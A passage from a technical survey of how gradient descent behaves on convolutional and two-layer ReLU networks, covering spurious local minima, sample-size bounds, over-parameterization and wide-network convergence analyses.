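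The convolutional network does not satisfy these assumptions. The Hessian has zero eigenvalues at the reversed filter, and the ReLU puts kinks into the sample's loss, where the slope changes abruptly. Because of these kinks, the sample's Hessian does not approach the population's as the sample grows. For example, at the spurious minimum for the teacher with two patches and a* = (1, −1), the second derivative of a single example's loss in a filter direction averages 0.218 away from the kinks, but the population loss has a second derivative of zero. The kinks contribute the remaining −0.218.

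*The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (2019) shows that the local minima of the empirical and population losses correspond even when some critical points of the population loss are degenerate. The result still assumes that the Hessians of the two losses are close, so it does not apply here either.

We can estimate what happens to the spurious minimum using only the gradient. A finite sample of size n adds a small random error to the gradient, proportional to 1/√n. An ordinary minimum with positive curvature moves by an amount proportional to this error. The spurious minimum is flatter, with a slope proportional to only δ² at an angle δ from the reversed direction. It therefore moves to an angle proportional to n^(−1/4), where the slope balances the error.

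In the example with two patches and p = 6, the tilt is about 0.65/√n and the slope is about 0.15δ², so they balance when δ is roughly 2.1/n^(1/4). The spurious minimum lies about 21° from the reversed direction with 1,000 examples and is still about 7° away with 100,000. It remains a minimum in both cases because the tilt can remove it only by exceeding the largest slope on the way up to the barrier, about 0.09. For that to happen, the sample would have to be as small as a few dozen examples.

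The global minimum is much more stable. With noiseless labels it does not move, because the teacher fits every example exactly. Label noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves the filter by about 1° when n = 1,000.

In the fixed-output network, the reversed filter leads to a flat saddle instead of a minimum. The tilt helps here because, to leading order, it makes the saddle strict, and gradient descent leaves a strict saddle more quickly.

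Brutzkus and Globerson expected their theorem to extend to finite samples through results like those of Mei and colleagues. Their Gaussian experiment, with 800 examples for 80 filter entries, suggests that the theorem does extend this way.

### Approximate gradient descent

Cao and Gu proved a guarantee for finite samples in the learned-output network, without overlap and with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. Their algorithm uses the same n examples at every step:

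1. Compute each example's error e, the label minus the network's output.
2. Average 2e Σⱼ aⱼZⱼ over the examples, add a small multiple of the result to the filter, and rescale the filter to length 1.
3. Update the output weights with an ordinary gradient step.

The exact gradient for the filter would have the ReLU's derivative, 0 or 1, in place of the 2 in the second step. (For other nonlinearities, the constant is 1 divided by the average of zσ(z) for a standard Gaussian z.)

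The replacement makes the proof easier. The ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 when a patch crosses the filter's boundary, so the exact sample gradient also jumps. Cao and Gu's update changes gradually with the weights, so they can check that it is close to its average at each point on a fine grid of weights and extend the result to the weights in between.

With unlimited data, the filter's update becomes

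w ← (1 − α‖a‖²) w + α(a·a*) w*, rescaled to length 1

where α is the step size. The output alignment a·a* again decides which way the filter turns. To first order in the step size, this sideways movement is the one that exact gradient descent makes on a filter of length 1, multiplied by 2π/(π − φ). That factor is 2 when the filter is right and 4 at a right angle, and it grows without limit as the filter approaches the reversed direction.

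Dropping the derivative therefore does not remove the spurious solution. If the filter is reversed and the output weights are optimal for it, the average update leaves both unchanged. When their alignment is negative, nearby filters turn towards the reversed direction faster than under gradient descent, because the large factor cancels the flatness. In the two-patch example with α = 0.1, the remaining angle shrinks by about 9% per step.

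The choice of signs at the start avoids the spurious solution. Cao and Gu use the same random start as for ordinary gradient descent, and one of its four sign combinations meets the starting conditions. From that combination, the algorithm converges geometrically until it reaches the limit set by the sample, but this is not guaranteed if a user tries only one combination.

Cao and Gu's method is gradient descent only in a loose sense. It updates the output weights using the exact gradient of the sample loss, but it does not update the filter that way. With plenty of Gaussian data, the method behaves like gradient descent with a filter step size that depends on the angle. A similar theorem for exact gradient descent is therefore plausible, but Cao and Gu do not prove one.

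### How many examples are enough

With n training examples, Cao and Gu's bound on the filter's final error is of the order of √((p + k)/n), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the teacher and the starting point. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about (p + k)/ε² examples. For a fixed ε, this grows in proportion to p + k, the number of weights in the network, which is far smaller than the kp weights of a single neuron connected to the whole input. With k = 30 and p = 9, the network has 39 weights and the single neuron has 270.

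They compare this with a lower bound from *How Many Samples are Needed* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) on the error that any method can guarantee for the worst possible teacher, even with unlimited computing time. For a convolutional network with learned output weights and label noise of standard deviation s, the lower bound on the root-mean-square prediction error is of the order of s√((p + k)/n). If only the filter is unknown, it is of the order of s√(p/n).

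Cao and Gu conclude that their sample size is optimal, but for ReLU networks this needs some qualification:

- Du, Wang and colleagues proved the lower bound for networks without a nonlinearity. A ReLU network has the same number of unknown weights, so a similar bound is plausible, but it would need its own proof.
- Cao and Gu claim the matching rate for nonlinearities whose average output under Gaussian inputs is zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent. For the ReLU, whose average is positive, their error bound for the output weights has an additional factor of order k.
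- The theorem also requires a minimum sample size. For the ReLU, it is at least of the order of k(p + k), because the condition on n involves a square that the paper's summary of it omits.
- This minimum depends on the starting signal as well. A random filter's cosine with the teacher's is only about 1/√p, which raises the printed requirement to at least the order of p²(p + k).

The last two requirements concern the start of the run. Once the filter and output weights are roughly right, the analysis can restart from that point with a much stronger signal.

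In Cao and Gu's experiments, 1,000 examples were enough for their method to converge. They ran 100 steps with k = 15 and p = 5, and again with k = 30 and p = 9, and compared their method with a version of Double Convotron that uses all the examples at every step. On ReLU networks both methods converged, Cao and Gu's more slowly but to a smaller error. With sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent nonlinearities, only Cao and Gu's method converged.

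It also worked on two kinds of non-Gaussian input that the theorem does not cover: points spread uniformly over a sphere, and cubed Gaussian numbers, which include many extreme values. Both distributions are symmetric about the origin, so these tests give little evidence about inputs such as pixel brightnesses, which are never negative.

For each plotted run, Cao and Gu chose the best of the four sign combinations by measuring the distance between the learned filter and the teacher's. Someone who doesn't know the teacher would have to compare the final losses instead.

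## What changes when there are several filters, or more than are needed?

For networks with several filters, researchers have proved that gradient descent succeeds when it starts close to the teacher, but they have not proved this for a random start. In fully connected networks, gradient descent from a random start often ends in a spurious minimum if the student has exactly as many hidden units as the teacher. Adding one or two units makes this much rarer. Very wide networks can fit any training labels from a random start, but they do so without finding the teacher.

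### Several shared filters near the teacher

Zhong, Song and Dhillon (2017), in *Learning Non-overlapping Convolutional Neural Networks with Multiple Kernels*, studied a network with m filters, each shared by all k patches. Every output weight is fixed at 1:

f(Z; w₁, …, wₘ) = Σⱼ Σᵢ σ(wⱼ·Zᵢ)

The inputs are Gaussian, the patches do not overlap, and a teacher network of the same form produces the labels. The number of filters, m, is at most the number of entries in each filter, p. The order of the filters makes no difference, so each global minimum has m! equivalent copies.

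Their proof starts with the curvature of the loss at the teacher's weights. If each filter wⱼ shifts by a small vector bⱼ, the output changes by the sum of bⱼ·Zᵢ over every filter j and the patches Zᵢ that activate it. The loss rises by half the average square of this change, so the curvature can be zero only if some nonzero shift leaves the output unchanged for every input. With ReLUs and linearly independent filters, no such shift exists, because each filter switches on and off at its own boundary, so shifts in the other filters cannot cancel its effect.

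This can fail for other nonlinearities. If t² replaces the ReLU and there are two perpendicular filters of equal length, rotating both in their common plane does not change the sum of their squared outputs, so the loss is flat along that rotation.

For ReLUs and perpendicular filters of length 1, the curvature is at least (¼ − 1/(2π))k ≈ 0.091k in every direction. The factor k appears because the patches are independent, so their variances add. The bound gets weaker if the teacher's filters are nearly parallel or have very different lengths.

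A loss with positive curvature in every direction throughout a region is strongly convex there, which means it is shaped like a bowl. Gradient descent with a small enough step size then shrinks the distance to the bottom by a constant factor per step. Zhong and colleagues proved that the Hessian of a finite sample's loss is also positive definite, with high probability, at any fixed set of filters close enough to the teacher's. The proof requires a number of examples at least proportional to the input dimension kp, times factors polynomial in the other quantities.

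This does not yet prove convergence for the ReLU, because it covers one set of filters at a time and gradient descent visits many. Their convergence theorem requires a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, and it uses fresh examples at every step. The population loss is easier to handle because it has continuous second derivatives wherever no filter is zero. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) showed this for fully connected networks in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. The convolutional network adds terms from different patches, but these depend only on the filters' lengths and are also smooth. The curvature therefore stays positive in some ball around the teacher, and gradient descent on the population loss converges from inside that ball.

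### A start computed from the data

To get into the region around the teacher, Zhong and colleagues use a tensor method, which estimates the filters from averages of the labels. With ReLUs, the simplest useful average for one patch Z is

E[y (ZZᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π)) Σⱼ w*ⱼw*ⱼᵀ / ‖w*ⱼ‖

where y is the label. This p × p matrix reveals which directions the filters span, but not the individual filters. For example, any two perpendicular filters of length 1 in the same plane give the same matrix.

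A third-order average is a tensor, a table of numbers with more than two indices. It is a sum of products in which each filter direction appears three times. If the filters are linearly independent, there is only one way to write the tensor as such a sum, so an algorithm can recover the directions one by one.

For the ReLU, however, the third-order average is zero, because the ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value, and neither part contributes at third order. The fourth-order average is not zero. Zhong and colleagues handle such cases by taking a higher-order average and multiplying it by a vector to reduce it to third order. Reaching a relative error ε takes on the order of p/ε² examples, with factors polynomial in m and in how unequal the filters are.

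Most of the search for the teacher's weights uses the labels and happens before gradient descent begins. A random start would rarely land in the guaranteed region, whose radius shrinks as the numbers of patches and filters grow. Two filters of five entries each have ten weights in total, so a ball around the teacher fills one ten-billionth of the volume of a ball ten times as wide. The theorem doesn't cover starting points outside the region.

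The true basin of attraction may be much larger. Zhong and colleagues ran gradient descent from several random starts in a small experiment with two patches, 1,000 examples and a squared ReLU, and every plotted run reached the global minimum. This is weak evidence about larger networks.

### How often fully connected networks get stuck

More is known about random starts in fully connected networks, which are the one-patch case of the network above. To see how the two are related, suppose the convolutional network averages over its patches, and let D be the combined error of its m filters on one patch. As with a single filter, the loss (without the factor ½) is

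ℓ = (1/k) E[D²] + ((k − 1)/k) (E[D])²

The term E[D²] is the loss of a fully connected network with m hidden units. The only other term depends on E[D], the difference between the student's and teacher's total filter lengths, divided by √(2π).

The computer-assisted proof in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* concerns the fully connected case. All the output weights are 1, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. No formula for the spurious minima was available, so Safran and Shamir searched for them and then certified what they found:

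1. Run gradient descent until the gradient is almost zero while the loss is still clearly positive.
2. Use exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the third derivatives at that point.
3. Show from these bounds that the loss is higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere.
4. Show that the loss cannot fall to zero within such a short distance, so this minimum is not global.

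The proof covers students and teachers of equal size, from 6 to 20 hidden units, and most teacher sizes from 8 to 19 when the student has one extra unit. It also holds in higher input dimensions. In high enough dimensions, random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the loss has spurious minima for almost all random teachers of these sizes.

They also counted how often gradient descent reached such minima, with 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes.

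| Teacher's hidden units | Runs stuck, student of the same size | Runs stuck, one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With six units, 3 of the 1,000 runs got stuck, and with fewer than six, none did. Among students with up to 20 units, no run got stuck when the student had at least two extra units.

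In the fully connected network, failure becomes almost certain as the student and teacher grow together. With a single shared filter, the success rate stays near or above one half regardless of the number of patches.

In *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network*, Luo, Wu and Lee (2018) proved that all local minima are global in a network with two hidden units. This cannot be true for all output weights, because Sandbrink and colleagues found spurious minima for two hidden units whose output weights have opposite signs.

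At the minimum with six hidden units, five of the student's units nearly match the teacher's and the sixth does not. If the teacher's weight vectors are the six coordinate directions, each of the five has an entry of 0.987 in its own direction, while the sixth has an entry of −0.60 where it should have 1. The five compensate by each adding 0.31 in the sixth direction. The student therefore still predicts the labels well, with a loss of 0.025 compared with about 1.02 for the best constant prediction.

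The lengths of the student's six vectors, calculated from the printed weights, add up to 5.976, almost the teacher's total of 6. The extra term for a network with several patches is therefore nearly zero at this point. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that networks with several shared filters have similar spurious minima. The smallest curvature at this minimum is only 0.0047, so even a small extra term might remove the minimum. The minima of larger networks are more robust, with an average smallest curvature of about 0.038 for 20 units.

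### Splitting a unit into two

Safran and colleagues explained part of the benefit of extra units. They take a spurious minimum and replace one hidden unit, with weight vector w, by two units with weight vectors αw and (1 − α)w, where α lies between 0 and 1. The wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is still zero. But the two units can now move in opposite directions, which a single unit could not do.

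The curvature for a single unit has two parts. One comes from the change in the unit's own output and is always positive. The other comes from the error that remains at the minimum and can be negative. If one copy of the unit shifts by a small vector and the other by its opposite, the changes in their outputs cancel to first order, so the positive part disappears. If the part from the remaining error is negative in that direction, the loss falls and the point is a saddle.

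They proved that at every spurious minimum at least one unit has this property, provided the student has no more units than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most the number of teacher units. They tested the length condition experimentally but did not prove that every minimum satisfies it. In at least 500 runs for each size from 6 to 100 units, every minimum they found satisfied the condition, and splitting any of its units would have produced a saddle.

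Extra units remove the strong convexity of the loss near its global minima. When the student and teacher have the same size, the loss is strongly convex around every global minimum, and the smallest curvature is again at least ¼ − 1/2π. If the student has even one extra unit, two student units can add up to one teacher unit in any proportion, so the global minima form connected sets. Safran and colleagues proved that every global minimum with no zero units then has points of negative curvature arbitrarily close to it. The local argument of Zhong and colleagues therefore does not carry over to fully connected students that are larger than their teacher. Most directions are still favourable, and the problem arises only when the shifts of units that share a teacher unit nearly cancel.

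### The hierarchy of spurious minima

Splitting explains what happens to the old minima, but a wider network may also have new ones. Huang and colleagues found some in fully connected networks with fixed output weights.

With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the inner products among the student's weight vectors and between the student's and the teacher's, so the method tracks these inner products instead of the weights. When the student and teacher have 17 units each, there are 442 of them, whatever the input dimension. A closed set of equations describes how the inner products change under gradient flow, and local minima are stable points of these equations.

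To solve these equations, Huang and colleagues assumed that the student's units form two groups, one pointing away from their teacher units and the other pointing roughly the right way, and that all units within a group are equivalent. When the student and teacher have the same size, this leaves 11 equations, which they solved numerically. The solutions are the families of minima with different numbers of misdirected units, and their losses closely match those at which simulated runs settle.

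The next table shows where their 10,000 runs per student size ended for a teacher with 17 units.

| Units pointing away | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

In Huang and colleagues' solver and simulations, adding one unit appears to remove the family of minima with a single misdirected unit, but families with two or more remain. In these, the extra unit helps compensate for the misdirected ones. According to Huang and colleagues, these minima are not copies of old ones with an inactive unit added, so they do not contradict the splitting theorem.

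The exact success rates are uncertain. In another comparison of training methods, the same paper reports that plain gradient descent succeeded in 64.2% of runs with one extra unit and only 77.5% with two. Its failure rates match Safran and Shamir's when there are no extra units, but are higher with one extra unit. With 17 teacher units, for example, its rate is 36.9% and theirs is 20.9%. Extra units help in all these results.

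How much surplus units help depends on whether they can be switched off. When Huang and colleagues fixed the length of every weight vector and kept the output weights at 1, two surplus units could not shrink to zero, and the lowest loss they found was about 0.355. Learning the output weights avoids this problem because the network can set those of the surplus units to zero.

### Adding a second shared filter

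The same ideas show what a second filter does to the spurious minimum of the learned-output network. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) studies splitting when the output weights are trainable. Both copies keep the original weight vector and divide the original output weight between them. Since the shares only have to add up to 1, one can be negative. The possible divisions form a set of stationary points with the same loss, which the paper calls a plateau.

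They proved that splitting a saddle gives a plateau made up only of saddles. If the original point is a local minimum with positive loss, the result depends on the inner Hessian, the part of the unit's curvature that comes from the remaining error:

- If it is positive in every direction, the plateau consists of local minima where all the shares are positive and of saddles elsewhere.
- If it is negative in every direction, the local minima are the points at which exactly one share is positive and all the others are negative.
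- If it has both signs, every point on the plateau is a saddle.

Their theorems concern fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities and finite data, so they do not cover shared filters with ReLUs. But the loss formula allows a direct calculation for the convolutional network.

Give the student two filters of length 1, with output weights a for the first and b for the second. Start at the one-filter spurious minimum by pointing both filters in the reversed direction and choosing any a and b that add up to its output weights. If the filters then separate by a small angle θ, the loss changes by about

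−(a·b) θ²/4

Turning both filters together changes the loss only to third order.

If a·b is positive, the point is therefore a saddle. In the example with two patches and a* = (1, −1), if both filters have equal output weights, turning them a quarter radian to either side of the reversed direction lowers the loss by about 0.005. If a·b is negative, separating the filters raises the loss, and the point is still a local minimum. This is the pattern Ding and colleagues found for a negative inner Hessian. A second shared filter therefore removes the spurious minimum in some cases but not all.

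These remaining minima cannot occur in the fully connected networks of Safran and colleagues, because all the output weights are fixed at 1 and both copies must contribute positively. The calculation does not show how often gradient descent ends at one of these minima, or whether a second filter creates other spurious minima.

### Very wide networks

A different kind of theorem guarantees zero training loss from a random start if the network is wide enough. Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, describe the standard setting. It is a fully connected network with m hidden units,

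f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x)

The output weights aᵣ are fixed at 1 or −1, and only the first layer is trainable. There are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, no two of which lie on the same line through the origin. The argument follows the errors on these inputs instead of the weights:

1. Let e be the list of the n errors. Under gradient flow it changes at the rate −He, where H is an n × n matrix. Its entry for two inputs is their inner product times the share of hidden units that respond to both.
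2. With many random units, this share is close to (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of H, called λ₀, is then positive.
3. Each unit contributes only a small part of the output, so small changes in many units are enough to correct the errors. Hardly any ReLUs switch on or off, and H stays almost constant.
4. With H almost constant, the errors shrink exponentially, at a rate of at least about λ₀.

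This is called a neural tangent kernel analysis, and H is the kernel. The wide network behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features.

A rough calculation shows how wide the network must be for this argument to work. For inputs of length 1 and labels of ordinary size, each weight vector moves by at most the order of n/(λ₀√m). The entries of H change by a similar amount, and its eigenvalues by up to n times as much. Keeping that change below λ₀/2 requires a width of the order of n⁴/λ₀⁴. Since λ₀ is at most ½, the argument needs at least 16 trillion units for 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. It shows only that this width is sufficient, so much narrower networks may also succeed.

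The same steps work for m shared filters with fixed output weights, except that each entry of H sums over all pairs of patches from the two inputs. The condition on the data must also be stricter. If the network averages over patches, two inputs with the same patches in a different order always get the same output, so H has an eigenvalue of zero and the network cannot fit different labels for them at any width.

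Zero training loss is a much weaker result than recovering a teacher. The argument does not depend on a teacher, so it works for any labels, including random ones. The weights hardly move, so no filter has to turn towards the right direction, and the theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions on new inputs. Safran and colleagues point out that such an analysis cannot explain how gradient descent learns a single ReLU neuron unless the width is exponential in the input dimension. Gradient descent on the population loss learns that neuron with just one hidden unit.

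Kolomyaki and colleagues extended the analysis to inputs multiplied by random noise during training. The loss still falls exponentially, but only down to a level set by the strength of the noise.

There are also mean-field proofs of global convergence for infinitely wide networks whose weights do move substantially. Huang and colleagues note that these proofs give little guidance on how wide a finite network must be. Neither approach explains why one or two extra units make such a difference.

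### Convolution without ReLUs

Without ReLUs, several layers of shared filters amount to a single convolution with a longer filter. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* proves that, with the squared loss and a mild condition on the training data, gradient flow on such a network converges to a critical point from every start. The hard part is showing that the weights stay bounded, since one filter could in principle grow without limit while another shrank, leaving the output unchanged. Given bounded weights, a general theorem about gradient flow gives convergence.

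This guarantees only that training converges to some point. For fully connected linear networks, earlier work had proved the stronger result that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. That result can fail with shared filters because they restrict which functions the network can compute.

For example, two layers with filters (a, b) and (c, d) and stride 1 act as the single filter (ac, ad + bc, bd). These are the coefficients of the product (a + bx)(c + dx), so the network can only produce filters whose polynomial has real roots (or is a constant or zero). If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the labels come from the filter (1.5, 0, 1), the loss is the squared distance between that filter and the network's. The network cannot match the filter exactly because 1.5 + x² has no real roots. The closest it can get is (1.5, 0, 0), with a loss of 1, but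 (0, 0, 1) is a local minimum with a loss of 2.25. Gradient flow that starts with both layers' filters near (0, 1) converges to this local minimum.

Even the favorable results for fully connected linear networks depend on leaving out the nonlinearity entirely. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves that, for almost all practical datasets, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units has infinitely many local minima.
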